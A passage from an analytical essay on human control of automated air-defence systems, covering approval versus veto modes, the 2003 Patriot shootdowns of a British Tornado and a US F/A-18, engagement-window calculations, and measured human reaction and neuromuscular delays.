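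Sheridan claimed little more than that for them, and wrote in his later book that guidance on design "was never intended in the original paper". *Adaptive Automation, Level of Automation, Allocation Authority, Supervisory Control, and Adaptive Control* (Sheridan, 2011) separates several ideas that other writers had treated as one. The level of automation concerns how much the machine does. Allocation authority concerns who may decide or change how jobs are divided between the person and the machine. Supervisory control is the arrangement of inner and outer loops, and adaptive automation changes the division of work while the system is running.

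Allocation authority is easy to overlook in a weapon. An officer who switches the system from approval to veto makes no decision about any particular target, but from then on the system will engage unless someone objects, instead of waiting for consent. The rest of the crew need to know about the change.

The criticisms are fair, but the distinction between approval and veto still holds. A level of automation is a poor guide to how well a crew will perform, but it specifies precisely what a machine will do if nobody responds, provided that everyone knows which level is in force. In 2003, someone in an American air-defence unit did not know which level was in force, and the results were harmful.

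### Patriot before 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. One switch changes it from requiring approval to allowing a veto. According to Hawley, who worked on it for more than 35 years, Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if a person authorises each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person halts the engagement. In either mode the operator can also abort a missile in flight, which leaves a short time to veto even an approved shot. No level on the ten-level scale combines approval before firing with a veto afterwards.

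Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is much more likely to misidentify something. Hawley and colleagues concluded from early studies that the automatic mode was unsuitable for use against conventional aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

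In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part in every step. The Army came home confident in the system, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but it had no effect.

He complained that automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few of what he calls "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence the computer's choices without switching the automation off.

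During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). The other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three people.

### The British Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March in British records, which use universal time), a Patriot missile hit the second of two Royal Air Force Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The aircraft had just begun to descend and was at nearly 18,000 feet (5,500 metres). The pilot and navigator died instantly.

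The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query asking it to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They launched in self-defence, complying with the rules of engagement.

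The British board of inquiry found a long list of contributory factors:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. They covered the many types available worldwide, when the board thought they should have reflected the known Iraqi threat.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
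- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters only through a radio relay and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The crew's training had emphasised generic threats over false alarms and the threats specific to Iraq.

The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a factor. The term referred to the battery's isolation from its headquarters, not to automatic firing.

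On this account a person approved the shot. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators likewise concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense", followed procedure and were not negligent. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the crew as acting on the computer's recommendation, which matches level 5. One reason for doubt is that Hawley writes that units found a way to "remain" in automatic mode after this incident, which suggests that at least some were already using it. But the British board had witness statements from both countries, and the crew had a minute to decide whether to engage before they launched, so their approval seems to have been necessary.

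If so, the default that is supposed to protect friendly aircraft, not firing unless the crew approves, was in place but did not protect the Tornado. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Withholding approval would probably have saved two lives, but the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

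In terms of the four stages, the crew controlled the decision but had very little control over the analysis. Their only independent check, the identification query, failed because of a fault in the aircraft and missing codes on the ground. The computer also counted the Tornado's lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the missing reply contributed both to the computer's error and to the crew's failure to catch it.

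### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before the system could fire, so units put their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, the system could then stay in automatic mode but could not engage anything until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In effect, this added an improvised approval step to a veto system. Nothing would be fired while the launchers were on standby unless someone acted, but once a launcher was ready, the system would fire unless someone intervened. The order to bring a launcher from standby to ready was a routine equipment instruction that contained no reference to a target or to firing.

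On 2 April, a Patriot radar showed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or did not remember in the rush that the batteries under his command were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired by itself.

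This type of interceptor uses its own seeker to find the target in the last part of its flight. Hawley explains that this one looked for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed on his way back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, which relies on contributions from users, puts the loss near Karbala at 00:45 local time on 3 April, when it was still 2 April in Washington.

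Other accounts describe the sequence differently. A 2004 Washington Post report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, gives the official conclusion that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary of the investigation did not explain how. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* describes an operator firing two missiles after approval.

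Hawley's account of how the launch came about deserves more weight. He led the Army laboratory's study of both incidents, which included reading the boards' documents and interviewing people who knew the system, whereas the database entry wrongly describes Patriot as a Navy system. His account also fits most of the official summary, because the command post and the batteries did believe that a missile was coming. It differs on whether anyone decided to shoot at it.

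By Hawley's account, nobody deliberately approved this shot. The director's order had the effect of approval, but he did not intend it that way, so it did not reflect a judgement about the target. Nobody vetoed the shot either, and the Army's board of inquiry treated that as the failure. It found that there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the finding showed hindsight bias.

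The board's position is hard to defend as a description of human control. A veto only works if the person knows that the machine is about to act and will do so unless stopped. The director thought the system still would not fire without his approval. By the time he could have learned otherwise, the missile was in the air, and he would have had to notice the launch, doubt the track and order an abort within its flight time. Although the firing was technically unvetoed, nobody had knowingly allowed it.

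The case also supports the objection of Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues. The director controlled the launchers' readiness, the batteries controlled their engagement mode, and the computer chose when to fire, so every job had an owner. The failure arose from how these jobs depended on one another, because "ready" meant something different in automatic mode and the director could not see, or did not recall, which mode was on.

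Sharkey cites the loss of both aircraft, which he dates to 2004, as an example of the errors that a fast veto causes. The record only partly supports this. The crew that shot down the Tornado most likely approved the shot, so that case fits his criticism of approval (level 3) instead. The F/A-18 was a veto case, but the main problem was that the director did not know he had a veto, and he might not have realized it even with a few more seconds.

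### After the shootdowns

Army investigators put much of the blame on training. Their board found that it emphasised "rote drills" and that crews had too little of it for such a lethal system. The Army's culture had encouraged "trusting the system without question", a phrase that Hawley quotes. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, described the crews' day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

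Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to. The rules required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, developers and users were content to say they had met the requirement even when the control amounted to little more than a person sitting at the console. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that Patriot move towards a "man-in-the-loop" design that gave operators more control over engagements.

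The most drastic change came during the war. After the loss of the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the units' authority to fire even in self-defence. They could engage a target only with specific permission from an Air Force controller outside the battery, which was the strictest form of approval.

Requiring crews to get a controller's approval before firing would have prevented both shootdowns, unless the controller had made the same mistake. Hawley objected that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, and wrote that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Nobody found out whether the requirement would have let missiles through, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for the batteries to engage.

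## The engagement window

How long a crew has to ask for permission, or to decide for themselves, depends on the engagement window, which runs from the first moment a crew can assess a target to the last moment a shot can still succeed. For a target that flies straight at the defender at a constant speed, the window is

*W* = (*R*₁ − *R*₂) / *v*

where *R*₁ is the target's range when the crew can first assess it, *R*₂ is its range at the last useful moment to fire, and *v* is its closing speed. *R*₁ is usually shorter than the range of first detection, because a radar may need several more looks at a new contact before anyone can tell where it is heading. *R*₂ is longer than the range at which the interceptor meets the target, because the target keeps coming while the interceptor flies.

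The machine needs part of the window for its own sensing, computing and launching. If those steps take *M* seconds, the human share of the window is

*H* = *W* − *M*

As on the imaginary ship, *M* excludes work that the machine can do while the officer decides. If *M* is larger than *W*, the machine is too slow even without a person.

### Three illustrative cases

The ranges and speeds below are invented, but the missile speeds are realistic. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a US Navy training text, describes anti-ship cruise missiles as the main air threat to the Navy's surface ships. It gives their speeds as about Mach 0.9 for slower missiles and above Mach 2 for faster ones. Near sea level, Mach 0.9 is a little over 300 metres per second.

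| Illustrative target | Speed | *R*₁ | *R*₂ | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower missile | 300 m/s | 20 km | 5 km | 50 s |
| Faster missile | 900 m/s | 20 km | 5 km | about 17 s |
| Grenade fired from 100 m | 300 m/s | 100 m at most | more than 0 | less than 0.33 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the window to a third and the human share to less than a third, because the machine's steps take as long as before. In a textbook example by Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, a defence needs 10 seconds between detecting a missile and launching at it, during which a missile at Mach 1 travels 3.43 kilometres. If *M* is also 10 seconds, the human share falls from 40 seconds against the slower missile to about 7 seconds against the faster one, a sixth as much.

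The grenade's flight lasts a third of a second. The engagement window is shorter, because the vehicle's sensors must first detect the grenade and the interceptor must reach it before it hits.

The formula is only a rough guide to real targets. Some cruise missiles weave, and a ballistic missile climbs, slows and then speeds up again as it falls, so its closing speed changes throughout the flight.

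### What physics fixes and what designers choose

A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth for most of its flight. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) explains that such missiles descend to within a few metres of the surface and may go undetected until they are very close. In normal air, a radar at a height of *a* metres can see a target at *b* metres out to roughly 4.12 (√*a* + √*b*) kilometres. A radar 20 metres above the water therefore cannot see a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away.

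The navy can increase that distance by mounting the radar higher, but not by adding computing power. Raising the radar to 30 metres adds about 4 kilometres, or 14 seconds against the slower missile and less than 5 against the faster one. A powerful enough radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 235 kilometres, but the ship could use that detection only if the aircraft could send it the data.

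The attacker chooses the speed, but according to the National Academies report, flying faster than sound reduces a cruise missile's range.

The defender's interceptor largely determines *R*₂. Suppose the ship must destroy the missile at least *D* kilometres away, and the interceptor flies at speed *u*. The interceptor takes *D*/*u* to get there, and in that time the missile covers *vD*/*u*. The last useful moment to fire therefore comes when the missile is at

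*R*₂ = *D* (1 + *v*/*u*)

If *D* is 3.5 kilometres and the interceptor averages 700 metres per second, *R*₂ is 5 kilometres for the slower missile and 8 kilometres for the faster one. The table uses 5 kilometres for both, so it overstates the defender's window against the faster missile, which is about 13 seconds rather than 17.

Doubling the interceptor's speed to 1,400 metres per second halves its flight time from 5 seconds to 2.5, so the crew gain only 2.5 seconds, whatever the missile's speed.

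Navies also layer their defences, with long-range missiles outside and guns or short-range missiles inside. A gun that can still succeed when the incoming missile is 2 kilometres away reduces the ship's final *R*₂ from 5 kilometres to 2, which adds 10 seconds against the slower missile. But a crew that uses those seconds to decide loses the chance to fire the outer layer and has only the gun left.

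Allowing time for a second shot can use up most of the window. Suppose the crew want to see whether the first interceptor has hit before they launch another of the same kind. With the 700-metre-per-second interceptor, they must fire the first one by the time the slower missile is about 7.1 kilometres away, so the window for that first decision shrinks from 50 seconds to 43. Against the faster missile, they must fire by 18.3 kilometres, which is less than 2 seconds after it comes within 20 kilometres, even if they can judge the first result and launch again instantly.

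When to start assessing is also a choice. Lieutenant Colonel Levi Itach, who headed the Israeli army's early warning branch, described the trade-off in The Times of Israel's *IDF officer lays out Code Red siren dilemmas*. His example was a Grad rocket with a range of 40 kilometres, which flies for two minutes. His soldiers receive notice of the launch after 5 seconds, and 5 seconds later more radars begin to narrow down where it will land. As the rocket climbs, the predicted landing area shrinks, but so does the time left to act. In this case the army gives residents 45 seconds to reach shelter.

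A crew deciding whether to fire faces the same trade-off Itach faced in deciding when to sound a siren, though a missile fired at an airliner does far more harm than a siren that sounds in too many towns. If the crew must be nearly certain of a target's course before they start to consider a shot, *R*₁ is shorter and so is the window.

### Published timings

*Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) cites an estimate by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre that at least thirty countries have human-supervised defences that can engage by themselves, for cases where a person may not be able to respond in time. Published timings for these systems are hard to compare because some give the machine's reaction time, others the incoming weapon's time to arrive, and a few the time a person has to decide. Only the last kind measures any part of *H* directly.

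**Vehicle protection.** AVePS, a German system made by Diehl, detects an incoming weapon, classifies it and works out whether it will hit the vehicle. If so, it turns a launcher towards the calculated meeting point and fires a blast grenade. According to one published figure, it reacts in under 400 milliseconds. An incoming grenade travelling at 300 metres per second covers 120 metres in 400 milliseconds, so if AVePS needed that long, it would be too late to stop the shot from 100 metres in the table.

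Another German system, AMAP-ADS, has a reaction time of roughly 500 microseconds according to New Atlas, in which the same grenade would move 15 centimetres. It destroys the grenade right next to the vehicle, so it does not have to send an interceptor out to meet it. The maker of AVePS argues for intercepting more than ten metres away, in an account reproduced in World Defense Review's *The active vehicle protection system of Diehl demonstrates superiority under fire* (2012). Some anti-tank weapons carry two charges, one behind the other, and an interception is very likely to set them off early. If that happens too close to the vehicle, the blast may still pierce it. Intercepting the grenade ten metres away leaves about 33 milliseconds less to respond, before counting the time the interceptor takes to get there.

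Neither reaction time is an official measurement, and the two may be measured from different events. Still, both systems have to finish within the grenade's flight time, which is a third of a second at 100 metres.

The US Navy describes the engagement window for Phalanx, a close-in gun, without giving a figure. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article from one of the Navy's weapons centres, Kunstmann (2025) calls such guns the last line of defence when a threat is seconds from impact and says designers built them to respond automatically, faster than humans can react.

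Goalkeeper, a similar Dutch gun, reportedly takes 5.5 seconds to detect and destroy a Mach 2 sea-skimming missile, according to an unofficial figure in Seaforces Online's *Goalkeeper CIWS*. In that account, the engagement starts when the missile is 1,500 metres away and ends at 300 metres. The missile travels at about 680 metres per second, so it covers those 1,200 metres in less than 2 seconds. Detection, tracking and aiming would take up most of the other 3.7 seconds. If a person added 3 seconds to that sequence, the radar would have to detect the missile 2 kilometres farther away for the gun to destroy it at the same place.

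The Navy's training text gives less than a minute between detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it. Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript* records a television report from early 2024 on the attacks on shipping. In it, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said the Houthis' ballistic missiles travel at about 3,000 miles per hour (1,340 metres per second) and a destroyer's captain has 9 to 15 seconds to decide. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, gave the same estimate of decision time and said his ship could see the missiles one to two minutes out.

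The captain's decision therefore takes 7.5 to 25 per cent of the time the missile is visible. The officers did not account for the rest. Some of it must go to the interceptor's flight and automated processing, and some probably goes to other sailors' checks before the captain has to decide. If so, the crew has more than 9 to 15 seconds in total, but several people use that time one after another. CBS News also reported that crews on the same deployment often have only seconds to decide whether to engage and which weapon to use.

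These are official statements, though the officers gave them in interviews and cited no measurements. The statements agree, and both officers were directly responsible for the ships involved.

The same television report describes a destroyer that used its close-in gun against a Houthi cruise missile about a mile (1.6 kilometres) away. At 300 metres per second, that missile would have been just over 5 seconds from the ship.

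Fiorenza reports in *Ukraine conflict* that MANTIS, a German gun system for protecting military camps from rockets and mortars, can acquire a target within 2 seconds and gives 20 to 30 seconds' warning. One gun then fires up to 36 rounds at 1,000 rounds a minute, which takes about 2 seconds. Once a person switches the system on, it runs automatically unless someone overrules an engagement. Fiorenza calls this having a "man in the loop", although at that stage the person can only veto an engagement. The warning time is the time until the attack arrives, so the time for a veto is shorter. Germany had deployed MANTIS abroad only once, to Mali and without its guns, so the figures do not come from combat.

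According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew had one minute to decide whether to engage the Tornado, but that deadline was for an incoming missile that did not exist.

When rockets are fired from Gaza, Israeli residents have 15 to 90 seconds to reach shelter, depending on how far away they live, according to DW. The operators of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, may have less time because the interceptor needs time to reach the rocket. An operator told Israel Today that crews decide "in a flash", and a soldier presses the switch that fires the interceptor.

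The engagement window can be much shorter than a weapon's total flight time, as it is for Arrow, another Israeli system. A missile from Yemen or Iran can reach Israel within 10 minutes, but Daily Alert reports that crews of the Arrow 3 interceptor must make launch decisions within seconds. Detection systems first have to identify the missile and work out where it is going. Arrow 3 also intercepts its targets far away and at high altitude, so it must be launched long before the missile would land.

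A slow target can leave a crew less time than a fast one. A small drone at 20 metres per second is far slower than any of these missiles, but a sensor may not recognise it until it is close. If the crew can first assess it at 1 kilometre and must fire before it comes within 200 metres, the window is 40 seconds, which is shorter than the window for the slower missile in the table.

### Several threats at once

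If five of the slower missiles come within range together and one officer handles them in turn, the officer has at most 10 of the 50 seconds for each. The machine also needs 10 seconds to process each missile. If it can process all five at once, the officer has 40 seconds left, or 8 per missile. If it must process them one at a time, and the officer can't make decisions while it is working, it uses all 50 seconds and the officer has none.

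Threats that arrive one after another form a queue. Suppose a new missile comes within range every 5 seconds, each has a 50-second window, and the officer takes 10 seconds to decide on each. Leaving out the machine's time, the officer finishes the ninth decision at 90 seconds, just as that missile's window closes. The tenth missile's window closes at 95 seconds, but the officer does not finish deciding on it until 100. A long window lets the officer fall behind for a while, but the queue keeps growing unless the officer decides faster, shares the work or has fewer decisions to make.

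The total number of threats matters less than how close together they arrive. The destroyer USS Carney faced an attack that included twelve drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours, according to Task & Purpose. Spread evenly, those fourteen threats would have arrived more than 40 minutes apart, but the crew still had only seconds to detect a missile and decide how to engage it.

Automated systems can also engage only a limited number of targets at once. According to NavWeaps, an unofficial reference site, Goalkeeper can track thirty targets and engages the four most urgent. The gun keeps each burst as short as possible so that it can move on to the next target, and NavWeaps reports that it is estimated to be able to handle two pairs of sea-skimming missiles 5 seconds apart. A person who took 5 seconds over each missile would soon fall behind if pairs kept arriving at that rate.

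Designers can reduce the number of decisions by having the computer filter the targets. Iron Dome's control centre calculates where each rocket will land, so the crew need not fire interceptors at those heading for open ground. If three of five rockets would fall harmlessly, the officer can divide the same 50 seconds between the other two, with 25 seconds for each, provided the computer has sorted them correctly. Sorting also keeps interceptors available for the rockets that threaten towns, according to the Israel Today operator.

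Adding people also helps, up to a point. Ynetnews' *'Failures happen, you can't stop'* describes a typical shift at an Israeli air-defence battery as five soldiers in a control trailer, including a commander, several people who handle interceptions and a technician. They can work on different targets at the same time. But if one officer must approve every launch, launches may have to wait for that officer. In The Jerusalem Post's *From North to South, these Iron Dome teams allowed Israel to control*, an Iron Dome officer describes giving the group approval to fire an interceptor at a target, and says each incident calls for its own decision.

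### When the evidence expires first

A window can also close because the system no longer rates its information about the target as reliable. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated a defence against a small drone flying in from the sea at 6 metres per second. The defenders had two quadcopters and a ground vehicle. Once someone authorised a mission, one quadcopter would intercept the intruder and the ground vehicle would observe it.

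The software listed a possible target if radar and a radio detector agreed. If a camera then also detected the object, the software issued a confirmed threat report, which stayed valid for 10 seconds. An authorisation stayed valid for 15 seconds. A mission could start only while a threat report and an authorisation for the same target were both valid.

With no delay in authorisation, the mission began about 12 seconds after a sensor first detected the intruding drone. Almost all of that time was spent waiting for the drone to fly into range of the other sensors, since the software's processing took very little. The acoustic sensor detected the drone first, but the software did not use sound to confirm a threat. When Borghoff and colleagues switched that sensor off, the measured time fell to about 5 seconds because the clock started later, although the defence worked no faster. Published reaction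 times for real systems can differ for the same reason.

Borghoff and colleagues then delayed the authorisation by 0, 5, 10 or 20 seconds after the first confirmed threat, with 20 runs for each delay. The mission went ahead in every run with a delay of up to 10 seconds, and in none with a delay of 20 seconds.

The intruder took about 8.5 seconds to cross the camera's field of view, while the software kept issuing new threat reports. The last report stayed valid for another 10 seconds, so the system had a valid threat report for about 18.5 seconds, with a range of 17.4 to 19.3 seconds across the 80 runs. An authorisation given after 20 seconds had no valid report to match, and the camera produced no new one in the 15 seconds before the authorisation expired.

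The deadline thus depended on the camera's coverage and how long the software treated reports as valid, not on the interceptor's speed. If the reports had stayed valid for 13 seconds, even the shortest of those periods would have exceeded 20 seconds, and the late authorisations should have worked. When the intruder came from behind, the fixed camera never saw it, so the software never confirmed a threat and there was no engagement window.

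Extending the validity of a report gives a supervisor more time but lets the system act on older information. In 10 seconds this drone moves 60 metres, while a missile at 300 metres per second moves 3 kilometres. Borghoff and colleagues also found that their software counted the 10 seconds from when it issued a report, although the camera image behind the report could already be about 2 seconds old. They recommend considering both the expected decision time and the sensors' reporting rate when setting the validity period. The simulation could not measure decision time, because a script issued every authorisation after a fixed delay.

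## Human response time and the neuromuscular delay

Unlike a script, a person cannot issue an authorisation after exactly 5 seconds. Human response time is the time from a signal appearing to the person's action taking effect. The neuromuscular delay is the last part of it, when the brain's command travels along the nerves and the muscles build up force. Some authors use "neuromuscular" for the whole response, which is misleading because most of the delay comes from seeing and deciding. A better display or a simpler choice can shorten the time spent seeing and deciding, but engineers can do little to shorten the neuromuscular delay.

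### From the screen to the button

Suppose an officer with a thumb already on a button has to press it when a symbol lights up on a console. The eye turns the light into nerve signals, and the first measurable response in the visual part of the brain comes roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds after a flash. Recognition takes longer. In 1996 Simon Thorpe and colleagues showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond only to those that contained an animal. The brain's responses to photographs with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

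The officer then has to choose a response, and it is hard to say when recognition ends and choice begins. Bompas, Sumner and Hedge (2024) explain in *Non-Decision Time* that visual information arrives early in the brain areas that prepare actions, often while other areas are still identifying the object. Muscles can begin to tense before the decision is final. The paper therefore treats recognition and choice as one process, which ends when the person can no longer stop or change the action.

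The command next travels from the brain to the muscle. Drawing on earlier studies, Bompas and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10 milliseconds if the limb is already moving and 50 if it is at rest. When the command arrives, the muscle becomes electrically active, and it produces force a little later. Electrodes on the skin can detect the electrical activity, so researchers can divide a response into the time before it begins and the time after.

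Škarabot, Folland and colleagues (2022), in *Startling stimuli increase maximal motor unit discharge rate*, timed the responses of 22 young men. Each sat in a rigid chair with one leg strapped to a force gauge and tried to straighten the knee "as fast and as hard" as possible when a light came on. One thigh muscle became active 269 milliseconds after the light on average, and another after 284. The delay between muscle activation and force was 20 milliseconds when measured from the first muscle and 26 when measured from the second.

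More than nine-tenths of the time from light to force had therefore passed before the muscle showed any activity. If the command took 50 milliseconds to travel along the nerves to the resting leg, the neuromuscular delay was 70 to 76 milliseconds, about a quarter of the total. The men took the other 220 to 235 milliseconds to see the light and start the response, although they had only one thing to do and had heard "get ready" about 10 seconds earlier.

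Changing the signal shortened the time until the muscles became active but left the interval between muscle activity and force about the same. When a moderately loud tone accompanied the light, the muscles became active 82 to 106 milliseconds sooner. Adding a tone to a console's signals would apparently save more time than an officer could gain from faster muscles. A startling noise of 110 decibels cut the time to muscle activity further, to about 150 milliseconds. Researchers think such a noise involuntarily releases a movement that the person has already prepared, so it would be a poor alarm for an officer who must decide whether to fire.

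### Why the published delays differ

The 20 to 26 milliseconds in the thigh study is among the shorter published figures for the delay between muscle activity and the resulting force or movement. Eilfort and Filli (2025), in *Reticulospinal modulation of muscle activation and electromechanical coupling*, measured a median of 57 milliseconds across 14 movements of the arms and legs. The 29 participants moved one joint as fast as they could after a moderately loud tone. The median for pulling the upper arm backwards was 101 milliseconds.

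Physiologists call this interval the electromechanical delay, but they define its end differently. Škarabot and colleagues ended it when a gauge first detected force, with the leg held still, whereas Eilfort and Filli ended it when cameras showed that the joint had turned by more than 0.2 degrees. Eilfort and Filli's figure should be longer even for the same muscle, because the muscle has to take up the slack in its tendons and get the limb moving before a camera can detect anything. Bompas and colleagues give 50 to 100 milliseconds for "motor time", which ends at the recorded response, such as a button press, and depends on the action and the device.

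Motor time, the interval after the muscle becomes active, is not purely mechanical, because it also depends on how the person approaches the task. *Speeding-up while growing-up* (Śmigasiewicz, Servant and colleagues, 2021) reports that strong pressure to respond quickly shortens it considerably, as does knowing in advance which hand to use. A stiffer button lengthens motor time but shortens the time before the muscle becomes active.

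| Stage | Measured time |
|---|---|
| Sensing | First response in the visual brain about 50–100 ms after a flash |
| Recognition | First sign about 150 ms after an easily recognised picture appears |
| Choice and motor command | Complete about 220–235 ms after a light if only one response is possible; later if there is a choice |
| Nerve conduction from brain to muscle | 10–50 ms |
| Muscle activity to first force | 20–26 ms in the thigh |
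| Muscle activity to visible movement | Median 57 ms across 14 movements; 101 ms for one shoulder movement |
| Muscle activity to recorded response | 50–100 ms |

The times in the first three rows are measured from the appearance of the signal, and the other rows each give the length of one interval. The last three rows use alternative measures of the end of a response, so they should not be added together. For an officer pressing a button, nerve conduction and motor time together take about 60 to 150 milliseconds. Adding motor time to the time before muscle activity in the thigh study gives a total of roughly 320 to 385 milliseconds. This is only an estimate, because it combines a leg movement from one study with button presses from others. It also leaves out the time an officer would need to move a hand to the button.

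### How choice adds time

The men in the thigh study had no choice to make. In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick measured how response time grows when people have to match one of several signals to the correct key. The relationship, now called Hick's law, is

*T* = *a* + *b* log₂(*n* + 1)

where *T* is the average response time, *n* is the number of equally likely signals, each with its own response, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the person and the task. The 1 allows for the person's uncertainty about whether any signal will come.

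Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 0.15 seconds, which is realistic for a simple laboratory task:

| Possible responses | Calculation | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 + 0.15 × 1 | 0.30 s |
| 2, such as "fire" and "hold" | 0.15 + 0.15 × 1.58 | 0.39 s |
| 3 | 0.15 + 0.15 × 2 | 0.45 s |
| 7 | 0.15 + 0.15 × 3 | 0.60 s |

The second button adds 0.09 seconds. Going from two buttons to seven adds another 0.21 seconds, which is more than the neuromuscular delay for a button press. Practice and an obvious match between signals and buttons reduce *b*, sometimes to almost nothing.

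Ray Hyman showed in 1953 that people respond faster to a common signal than to a rare one. An officer who has approved 50 shots in an exercise and refused none will probably take longer to refuse the next one than to approve it, even if the two buttons are side by side.

The layout of the controls also affects response time. Śmigasiewicz and colleagues asked 114 children and 15 adults to press a left or right button depending on which picture they saw. When the picture appeared on the opposite side from the correct button, people took longer and made errors in 5 per cent of trials instead of 2. The extra time came before the muscle became active, with no detectable change in the time from muscle activity to the press.

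Hick's law applies when people already know what each signal means. An officer looking at an unclear radar track has to work out what it means, which can take far longer.

### Cancelling an action

An officer may begin to press "approve" just as the display changes to show a friendly aircraft. Psychologists study how people cancel an action like this with the stop-signal task. People press a button whenever a signal appears, but on some trials a second signal follows, which means they should not press. The experimenter adjusts the gap between the two signals until people stop in time on about half of those trials.

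Gordon Logan and William Cowan explained the results of stop-signal experiments in 1984 as a race between going and stopping. If people manage to stop half the time, the two processes finish at about the same moment on average. Suppose someone normally responds 450 milliseconds after the go signal and stops half the time when the stop signal comes 220 milliseconds after it. Stopping then takes about 230 milliseconds, the difference between the two. Healthy young adults usually need about 200 to 250 milliseconds to stop.

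A stop signal that arrives too late has no effect on a button press. For eye movements, Bompas and colleagues put the point of no return about 20 milliseconds before the eye starts to move. That point is harder to locate for the hand, because a muscle can begin to tense and then relax without completing the press.

Bompas and colleagues measured the part of a response that new information cannot influence, using experiments in which a second image appears just after the target. The second image can delay only responses that would have come more than a certain minimum time after it appeared. That minimum is the time the image needs to reach the decision process plus the time a completed decision needs to produce a movement. Across 11 data sets from people and monkeys, the minimum varied with the image's brightness, colour and size, but not with attention or deliberate caution. An officer's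 caution can therefore lengthen the decision, but it does not change how long before the movement a warning must appear to affect it.

Vetoing a machine's shot takes a full human response time, because the officer has to notice what the computer is about to do, decide against it and press a button. The same is true of aborting a Patriot missile after launch. Stop-signal times measure how quickly people in the laboratory hold back a movement of their own, so they don't show how quickly a person can veto a machine.

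### Steering with a delay

An operator who aims a gun by hand has to respond continuously. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974), a report for NATO's aerospace research group, brings together three decades of experiments on this kind of control. In the basic experiment, a person watches an error on a screen and moves a stick to keep it at zero while a random-looking signal disturbs it.

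One experienced pilot's delay depended strongly on the machine being controlled. When the stick set the speed of movement, the pilot's stick movements looked like a scaled copy of the error 0.14 seconds earlier. When the stick set the acceleration, the pilot had to respond to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds. With a mildly unstable machine, it was only 0.07 seconds. These values came from matching curves by eye, but they differ too much for the method to explain, and the pilot's nerves and muscles were the same throughout.

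McRuer and Krendel found that people adapt to the machine in such a way that the person and the machine together behave much the same from task to task. Their crossover model describes the combination as

*G*(*s*) = *ω*c · e^(−*τs*) / *s*

Here *s* is a variable that control engineers use to turn equations about change over time into algebra. Dividing by *s* means adding up over time, and e^(−*τs*) means a delay of *τ* seconds. The crossover frequency, *ω*c, measures how strongly the person and machine correct an error. It is in radians per second, and one full cycle is 2π radians. The output changes at a rate equal to *ω*c times the error *τ* seconds ago. If *ω*c is 2 and the error was 3 degrees *τ* seconds ago, the output moves at 6 degrees per second to reduce the error.

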